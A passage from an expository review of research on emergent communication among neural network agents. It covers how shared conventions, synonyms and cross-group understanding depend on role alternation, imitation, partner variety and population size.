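The argument fails if hearers can store synonyms. Suppose agent 3 opens the switch on hearing either "ba" or "mi". Agent 1 can say "ba" for red and agent 2 can say "mi", and agent 3 will understand both. Three agents who all talk to each other could each use their own word for each of the two states, six words in all, and never fail to coordinate. No two would use the same word for the same state, so conventionality would be zero.

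The argument supports only a weaker claim, that two speakers who share a hearer can't use the same signal for different things. They may still use different signals for the same thing, as in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, where neural listeners learned each speaker's own words.

In the experiment with three mutual partners, synonyms had almost disappeared by the end, so this exception hardly arose. It may have mattered more in the other experiments. For the four agents in two groups, Kondylidis and colleagues report an "alignment" score of 0.86 within groups and 0.64 overall, but they don't define the score. If it is the average agreement between pairs of agents, the average across groups would be about 0.53, close to the 0.50 expected by chance. If the argument held fully, the score within groups would be 1, so some agents that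 shared their hearers apparently still differed.

The argument would also not apply to a hearer that recognises its partners. A CHAI agent can learn that "ba" means red when one partner says it and green when another does, so its partners don't have to agree with each other.

### Do the actions have to be hidden?

If agent 1 said "ba" for red and could see its partner open the switch in response, it would learn that opening is right for red. It could also learn that "ba" means "open" and open the switch the next time it heard "ba". Agent 1 would then learn both roles from one exchange, and opposite codes would be unlikely to last.

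Opposite codes can't arise in most of the earlier simulations. An agent in the naming game uses one list of words for both speaking and hearing, and Barr's agents use the same mappings in both roles. The maze players follow a rule of describing positions the way their partner just did, which also prevents opposite codes, but they can follow it only because they can work out what their partner meant.

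Kondylidis and colleagues chose separate rooms as an extreme case of agents that perceive the world very differently, such as people and machines. Real partners would usually have more in common. A person and a robot that can both see the switch have a much easier task, but only if they use what they see to connect the two roles.

The game's small size also matters, because with two states, codes are either identical or completely opposite. Kondylidis and colleagues therefore tried a game with three states and three actions, and another with unequal rewards. In the second, the right action earned 3 in one state and 1 in the other, and a wrong action lost the same amount. This gives hearers a reason to ignore the signal, because always choosing the action for the more valuable state earns an average of 1, half the maximum. They report that the same two conditions held in both games, but give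 no figures.

More states should make the problem worse for pairs. Three states allow six codes in each direction, so if the two directions settle independently, only one pair in six will share a code completely. On average, an agent would correctly read one of its own three signals, or one of ten if there were ten states.

A much larger game produced the same result. Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, trained neural networks that each saw half of an image and had to agree on the right caption out of ten. Pairs became good at this, but when an agent was paired with itself, success fell to 10%, the same as guessing. In groups of three to ten agents that all played with each other, agents understood themselves as well as they understood others. Both players chose from the same kind of captions, so the result doesn't seem to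 require hidden actions like those Kondylidis and colleagues used. It is enough that an agent's training doesn't tie its speaking to its listening.

Two agents can coordinate without sharing meanings even when each plays both roles. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019), one neural network saw a fruit and the other saw two tools, and they exchanged messages until one of them picked a tool. Roles were assigned at random in each game. Pairs chose the better tool in 97% of games, but an agent playing with a copy of itself did so in only 67%.

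Agents trained without any communication reached 88%, because some tools are useful for most fruit, so the 67% is not evidence of partial understanding. Bouchacourt and Baroni also trained a program to work out from the messages which fruit and tools the agents had. It did much better than its baseline when the agents kept the roles they had during its training, but no better when they swapped roles.

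In *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020) varied which of ten neural networks could communicate with each other. Two agents earned a reward when they chose the same one of four actions, but lost some of it if they chose any action too often. When all the agents could communicate with each other, they developed almost the same code for speaking and listening. In a ring, where each agent had two neighbours, they formed local dialects, and an agent could use completely different vocabularies for speaking and listening.

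A ring of ten agents can be divided into two groups, so under the shared-hearer argument, its agents can speak one way and listen another. But if every exchange succeeds through the signals, the ring can have at most two ways of speaking. The dialects suggest that many exchanges didn't succeed that way. Dubova and colleagues think that agents in the ring learned to vary their actions and avoid the penalty, but often failed to coordinate through their messages. Yet the ring had the highest average reward of all the networks tested.

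## Neural networks with one partner, many partners and strangers

Graesser and colleagues found that neural networks could understand copies of themselves only if they had learned in groups of at least three. Group size made little difference beyond three. The average pair succeeded 75% of the time after about 150,000 to 200,000 plays per agent, whether the group had two members or ten. In the naming game, by contrast, each agent needs more exchanges in a larger population.

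Experiments with people had suggested that larger groups develop more systematic languages. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect in neural networks in *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication*. Half of their agents only spoke and half only listened. A speaker described an object with four attributes in a string of symbols, and the listener had to work out all four attributes from the string. Larger populations did no better than smaller ones. Their speakers' languages weren't more alike, similar objects didn't get more similar messages, and listeners weren't better at understanding messages about new objects.

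Rita and colleagues suspected that their agents were too uniform, so they made some learn faster than others. With this variation, increasing the population from 2 speakers to 20 did help, and the speakers came to use nearly the same messages. A likely reason is that larger populations more often include some very slow listeners. A slow listener hardly changes while the speakers learn, so the speakers all adapt to the same target. But a large population isn't essential, since two fast speakers with two slow listeners did better than any of the large mixed populations.

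### Speaking and listening with the same networks

In the populations that Rita and colleagues studied, no agent ever had to use a word it had heard. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, which Toquebiau and colleagues published in 2026, tests how much this matters. One exchange goes as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the listener.
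2. Both see the same scene. In one version, this is a set of ten faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only the speaker knows which face is the topic.
3. The speaker sends one of 100 symbols, which have no meaning at the start.
4. The listener picks a face. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.
5. If the listener is wrong, it finds out which face was the topic.

Each agent consists of two small networks, one for faces and one for symbols. Together they give every combination of a face and a symbol a similarity. A listener picks the face most similar to the symbol it received. A speaker looks for a symbol that fits the topic and doesn't fit the other faces, using this score:

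score = similarity to the topic − ln(sum of e^similarity over the other faces)

Suppose a scene has only three faces. The symbol "ba" has a similarity of 3 to the topic, and of 3 and 0 to the other two. For "ku", the similarities are 2, 1 and 0. The scores are:

ba: 3 − ln(e³ + e⁰) = −0.05
ku: 2 − ln(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.69

The speaker almost always says "ku", even though "ba" fits the topic better, because "ba" fits one of the other faces just as well. Reitter and Lebiere's simulated Pictionary players couldn't take the other options into account like this, and drew things that suited Brad Pitt as well as Robert De Niro. When Toquebiau and colleagues made their agents choose the symbol most similar to the topic, regardless of the other faces, success on CelebA fell from 97.4% to 38.1%.

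Each agent uses the same two networks for speaking and listening. If it learns as a listener that "ku" goes with a certain face, it also becomes more likely to say "ku" for that face. The opposite codes that Kondylidis and colleagues found in pairs would therefore be very unlikely to persist here.

### Learning to imitate

After a success, the speaker becomes more likely to use the same symbol in a similar scene and less likely to use its competitors. After a failure, it changes nothing. The listener learns from every exchange, by reducing a quantity called the loss:

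loss = −ln(chance of picking the right face) − 0.2 × ln(chance of using the speaker's symbol itself)

The first part trains the listener to understand the speaker. The second trains it to imitate the speaker by making it more likely to choose the same symbol for the same face. If a listener had an 80% chance of picking the right face but only a 5% chance of using that symbol itself, the two parts would be 0.22 and 0.60, so an exchange that the listener understood well can still change how it speaks.

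As in the naming game, only the listener learns from a failed exchange, but here it changes gradually.

### Conventionality with and without fixed roles

To measure conventionality, Toquebiau and colleagues show the same scene and topic to all the agents and count how many use each symbol. If *u* is the number of agents that use a symbol and *N* is the number of agents, then

conventionality = sum of *u* × (*u* − 1) over all symbols / (*N* × (*N* − 1))

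The published figures are averages over 1,000 scenes that the agents hadn't seen in training.

The table shows the results for ten agents after two million exchanges about CelebA faces. With fixed roles, five agents always spoke and five always listened. Effective vocabulary is the number of distinct symbols that make up 95% of everything the population says. It doesn't measure what agents use each symbol to mean.

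| | Success | Conventionality | Effective vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating roles, with imitation | 97.4% | 82.7% | 36 |
| Alternating roles, without imitation | 98.6% | 68.4% | 77 |
| Fixed roles, without imitation | 88.5% | 13.8% | 62 |

If nine of ten agents used the same symbol in every scene, conventionality would be 80%. Agents that alternated roles and imitated each other scored slightly higher. With fixed roles, only five agents speak. If two of them shared a symbol and the other three each used their own, conventionality would be 10%, which is close to the actual result.

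The listeners in the fixed-role population learned what each speaker meant by its own symbols. The clearest evidence comes from a simpler version with two everyday objects per scene. Agents that alternated roles and imitated each other had an effective vocabulary of 4 symbols, while the fixed-role population had 20, as we would expect if each of the five speakers had its own four. Conventionality in the fixed-role population was 1.6%, so the speakers shared almost no conventions, yet 97.9% of exchanges succeeded.

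Fixed-role agents also learned more slowly, so their low conventionality might only mean that they needed more time. To check this, Toquebiau and colleagues trained both kinds of population on CelebA until they reached 95% success. This took about 500,000 exchanges with alternating roles and 20 million with fixed roles. Conventionality was 74% with alternating roles and 16% with fixed roles, so a population can communicate well for a long time without its speakers converging.

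Imitation raised conventionality in the fixed-role population only from 13.8% to 18.9%. Its listeners never speak, so nobody hears the words they have learned to imitate. In Reitter and Lebiere's simulation, communities also did worse when agents no longer swapped roles after every concept.

### When symbols run short

Speakers with fixed roles can keep private words only if there are enough symbols. Their conventionality was 80.5% when the whole population had ten symbols and 6.1% when it had 500. This fits the shared-hearer argument that speakers with a common hearer can't use one symbol for different things but can use different symbols for the same thing. When symbols are scarce, speakers have none to spare for synonyms and have to agree.

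Agents that alternated roles were much less sensitive to the number of symbols available. Whether they had 35 symbols or 500, they used 31 to 35 of them and kept their conventionality above 81%. With ten symbols they agreed even more, but succeeded in only 76.1% of exchanges. With two symbols, success was 19.8%, which is almost the best possible result because a listener that receives only two different messages can distinguish at most two of the ten faces.

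A highly conventional code can therefore be a poor one. Too much imitation can also reduce success. When Toquebiau and colleagues raised the weight on imitation from 0.2 to 1, conventionality on CelebA rose from 82.7% to 87.3%, but success fell from 97.4% to 89.3%.

### A thousand agents and one newcomer

With the simpler two-object scenes, Toquebiau and colleagues also compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. After an average of 100,000 exchanges per agent, success was 99.0%, 97.4% and 95.9% respectively. Conventionality was between 91% and 92% at all three sizes. Larger populations took longer to converge, but seemed to be approaching the same level.

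These agents were no longer strangers by the end, because the population of 1,000 had 499,500 possible pairs and went through 50 million exchanges, an average of about 100 per pair. In Barr's population of 10,000, an agent had met less than 2% of the others by the time they all agreed. The neural network results therefore show that a shared code can form among many agents, but not that it can form when most of them have never met.

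In a separate experiment, Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 100 agents to talk about colours until they reached 95% success, with a different weight on imitation in each population. A new agent then joined as a listener. It needed about 10,000 exchanges on average to reach 95% success in populations without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 in populations with an imitation weight of 1.

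The newcomer presumably learned faster because it had fewer synonyms to learn and heard each symbol used more consistently. This benefit of conventionality is easy to miss if we look only at success among existing members, since all these populations had reached the same 95%. The experiment measures how fast a newcomer can learn the code, but not how well it would do in its first exchange. The newcomer never spoke, so the experiment also doesn't show how well the others would understand it.

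### Keeping a partner for 10, 100 or 500 exchanges

In all the experiments so far, agents changed partners after every exchange. It is more common to train neural networks in batches, where two agents go through, say, 100 scenes together before each adjusts its network once, using the average of what happened. With batches, agents therefore both learn less often and stay with the same partner for longer.

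Toquebiau and colleagues separated the two effects with 100 agents and ten million exchanges about CelebA faces. In both the "batched" and "paired" populations, agents kept a partner for 10, 100 or 500 exchanges. Batched agents learned once, at the end of those exchanges, while paired agents learned after each one. The numbers in the table come from this experiment.

| Exchanges before changing partners | Partnerships per agent | Times an agent learns, paired | Times an agent learns, batched |
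|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| 500 | 400 | 200,000 | 400 |

Success fell in the paired populations as the re-pairing interval grew. Less frequent learning can't explain the fall, because these agents learned equally often at every interval. In the batched populations, success and conventionality fell as the batches grew.

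At intervals of 10 and 100, the paired agents did better than the batched ones, so learning after every exchange helps even when partners change less often. At 500, the paired agents had no advantage, although they learned 500 times as often. The harm from such long partnerships seems to cancel the benefit of learning more often.

One probable cause is that the networks, unlike the CHAI agents, have no separate memory for each partner. Everything an agent learns changes the same two networks. During 500 exchanges with one partner, it can adjust to that partner's habits and lose some of what worked with others. A batched agent stays the same throughout a partnership and then updates its networks once, so it has less opportunity to drift towards one partner's habits.

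The learning rate could explain part of the result. Toquebiau and colleagues chose the best rate for each batch size, but they gave all the paired populations the rate that had worked best when agents had a new partner every time. A lower rate might have reduced the harm from long partnerships.

The choice of test partners also matters. The program tested each speaker with listeners drawn at random from the whole population. Becoming very good at talking to its latest partner would barely raise an agent's score, since that partner was only one of 99 possible listeners. The workbench, where fixed pairs did better, scored agents only with their current partners.

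No pair in this experiment stayed together permanently. Even at the longest interval, an agent had 400 partnerships, enough to meet about 97 of the other 99 agents at least once. If the 100 agents had formed 50 fixed pairs with unrelated codes, each would understand its own partner and guess with everyone else. Their success in this test would be about

(1/99) × 100% + (98/99) × 10% = 11%

Somewhere between 500 exchanges and forever, success must therefore collapse, but the experiment doesn't show where.

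### Two comparisons with permanent partners

*Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* compares fixed pairs with changing partners. Its agents first learn English colour words from human data, then play a game in which the listener must pick the right colour out of three. Some speakers kept one listener for 30 rounds of training, each with about 12,400 games. Others spent six rounds with each of five listeners, or one round with each of 30. All speakers had the same total amount of practice, so the main difference was how often they changed partners.

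Speakers with more listeners were slightly less accurate, but their colour words had more natural meanings. In human languages, if two shades share a name, the shades between them usually do too. With a single listener, a word often came to cover scattered patches of colour. The pair could still understand each other because the listener could learn the same patches.

Zhang and colleagues had expected many listeners to make such private arrangements harder. Their speakers never listened, so the study shows the effect of a variety of listeners without role alternation. The agents also started from a human language rather than building their conventions from nothing.

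Fitzgerald (2019), in *To Populate Is To Regulate*, compared permanent pairs with populations of 6 and 10 agents, in which each agent went through four partnerships of about a million training steps each. Fitzgerald then formed new pairs of agents from separate populations and gave them a harder version of the game. Agents from the populations learned to communicate faster and better than agents from permanent pairs.

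Before the new pairs met, Fitzgerald erased the parts of each network that produced and interpreted messages and kept only the part that processed images, so the test didn't show whether the agents' conventions worked with strangers. Training with a variety of partners had apparently taught the agents to notice more useful things in the images. Agents from populations of 6 did better than those from populations of 10, but each average covers only four new pairs, so this difference may be due to chance.

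### Foraging in pairs and threes

Two agents that never change partners can also develop a code that looks better than it is. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) placed pairs of agents on a five-by-five grid with two items of different value. Each agent saw only the squares around it and the value of one item. To succeed, both had to pick up the more valuable item at the same time. They couldn't see each other, but each could send one of four symbols at every step.

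The agents learned by trial and error and shared no parts of their networks. The table compares pairs with groups of three, in which the program drew a new pair for every game. Language similarity, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average overlap between the strings of symbols that two agents send in the same situation.

| | Language similarity | Success with another agent | Success with own copy |
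|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.215 | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents that also practise with themselves | 0.598 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Three agents | 0.527 | 97.7% | 94.4% |

Similarity more than doubled from two agents to three, then rose slowly and levelled off in larger groups. The value of 0.215 for pairs means that they had no common language, because two random strings drawn from four equally common symbols would match in about a quarter of their positions.

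Agents in pairs succeeded with a copy of themselves only 6.5% of the time, which is also lower than we would expect if they simply couldn't understand each other. In a somewhat different test, agents with no means of communication still succeeded about 40% of the time. The agents in pairs probably misread their own messages systematically, like the pairs with opposite codes in the game with the switch.

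Pairs of agents solved this problem without a third agent by practising with themselves. Their messages were the most systematic of any group size, meaning that similar situations led to similar messages. But Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of an effective language, because the code could be overfitted to one partner and fail with others. This suspicion is reasonable, but they didn't test it by matching these agents with agents from other pairs.

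One experiment tested agents that had never met. It arranged 15 agents in a ring, and each practised only with its two neighbours. When agents also practised with themselves, communication success and the similarity of their languages declined gradually with distance around the ring. Without this self-practice, an agent might speak more like a distant agent than like its neighbour.

The shared-hearer argument explains why. Agents two places apart share a hearer, but direct neighbours don't. In a ring of 15, the shortest chain of shared hearers between two neighbours has seven links. Hearers can tolerate small differences between speakers, and these can add up over seven links.

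Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues note that Kim and Oh had found the opposite effect of size, with languages becoming less similar in larger populations. They suggest this happened because communication went only one way, so listeners adapted to each speaker's language. The fixed-role populations in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* support this explanation.

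### Drawing for strangers from separate groups

In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) tested whether neural networks that communicate by drawing can understand strangers from entirely separate groups at the first attempt. These strangers have no chance to learn the other group's code first, as a newcomer to a population can, and they are not connected through other agents, as distant members of a ring are.

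The drawer sees an image and produces 20 straight strokes. The guesser sees the drawing and ten images, one from each category, and must pick the right category. The matching image is a different example from the one the drawer saw, so if the drawer saw one handwritten 7, the guesser must recognise another. Kim used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles).

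For each group size, Kim trained 16 separate groups, in which any member could play with any other. Training stopped once members understood each other in 95% of games with digits, or 60% with photographs. This kept larger groups from doing better with strangers merely because they communicated better in general. Drawers then played with guessers from the other 15 groups.

| | Strangers, groups of 1 | Strangers, largest groups | Members of the same group |
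|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.229 | 0.898 (256 agents) | 0.95 |
| Small photographs | 0.157 | 0.460 (64 agents) | 0.60 |

Guessing would score 0.10. If we subtract this from every score, strangers from the smallest groups were 15% as successful as members of the same group with digits, and 11% as successful with photographs. For strangers from the largest groups, the figures were 94% and 72%.

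For the largest groups with digits, the median was 0.974, well above the average of 0.898. So most combinations of groups understood each other almost perfectly, while a minority did much worse.

A group of one is a single agent whose drawing network practises with its own guessing network. Because the two networks share no parameters, the agent works much like a fixed pair of one drawer and one guesser. Making these networks four to five times as large didn't help with strangers. Success rose with group size in every variation Kim tried, including fewer or more strokes and a choice of five images instead of ten.

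### Why strangers understand the drawings

Kim's explanation is that agents with many partners can't rely on private signs, so they draw what the image looks like. To test this, Kim trained other networks to make drawings that resembled the images as closely as possible, without communication. Larger groups made drawings that were closer to the drawings from these networks. Agents whose drawings were further from those drawings did worse with strangers, with correlations between −0.50 and −0.74.

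These correlations pool agents from groups of all sizes. Resemblance and success with strangers both rise with group size, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. A stronger test would compare agents from groups of the same size, or reward agents in small groups for drawing more realistically. The drawings also look abstract to people, so we wouldn't easily recognise whatever resemblance the networks use.

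In larger groups, members drew less like one another, but agents from different groups drew more alike. In the largest groups, drawings by members of the same group differed nearly as much as drawings by members of different groups, so an agent's group made little difference. By our measure, conventionality within the group must have fallen, or at least the drawings became more varied, as success with strangers rose. Toquebiau and colleagues found that agreement within a population made its code easier for a newcomer to learn. Kim's agents needed less agreement because their drawings gave strangers other clues to their meaning.

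This fits the human Pictionary study, where outsiders also understood late drawings from communities more easily than late drawings from fixed pairs. But Kim compares groups only at the end of training, so we can't tell whether the agents' drawings became harder for outsiders to understand over time, as the human drawings did.

### Variety on both sides

Kim also trained groups with one guesser and many drawers, and groups with one drawer and many guessers. In both, success with strangers rose much more slowly than in groups where everyone played with everyone.

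With a single guesser, all the drawers can adapt to its peculiarities. A guesser in another group has different peculiarities, so the drawings don't carry over. Likewise, with a single drawer, all the guessers can adapt to its style. Richie and colleagues found that a central person can help a group agree on gestures. But a central agent seems to make communication with strangers harder, because outsiders don't share the conventions that a group forms around one individual.

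Kim concludes that exchange has to be two-way, with agents both interpreting varied drawings and producing drawings that varied partners can interpret. But each agent's drawing and guessing networks are separate, and what it learns as a guesser doesn't change how it draws. The experiment therefore shows that having many drawers and many guessers helps, but not that each agent needs to play both roles, which is what mattered for the agents that talked about faces.

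### Strangers with arbitrary symbols

Larger groups don't necessarily help strangers in the same way if agents use arbitrary symbols. If two separate groups each assign ten symbols to the ten digits, their codes will match on one digit on average, so strangers will do no better than by guessing, whether each group has one member or 256. A larger group may agree more firmly on its own code, but that doesn't make the code more like another group's.

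Kim makes this point about symbols but does not test it, because all the groups in the study communicated by drawing. The point does not always hold. For example, copies of one language model may prefer the same word from the start, so separate groups can agree without contact.

Communities with different arbitrary codes generally need contact to understand each other, and Graesser and colleagues measured how much. They trained two communities of ten agents separately, then let some members of each play with some members of the other. When 10% of the possible pairs across the two communities could play, the rate of successful communication between the communities reached 42% after 200,000 plays. With 20% of pairs it reached 66%, and allowing more pairs hardly improved it. Agents with no partner in the other community also learned to communicate with it, only slightly later than those that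 had one.

If one community was clearly larger, the smaller one replaced its code with the larger one's. Communities of equal size ended up with a mixture of both codes, which gave agents fewer ways to express the same thing.

Graesser and colleagues also connected five communities in a chain, so that each had contact only with its neighbours. Agents from neighbouring communities understood each other almost as well as agents from the same community did. Communication success fell quickly with distance, and agents from opposite ends of the chain did hardly better than chance.
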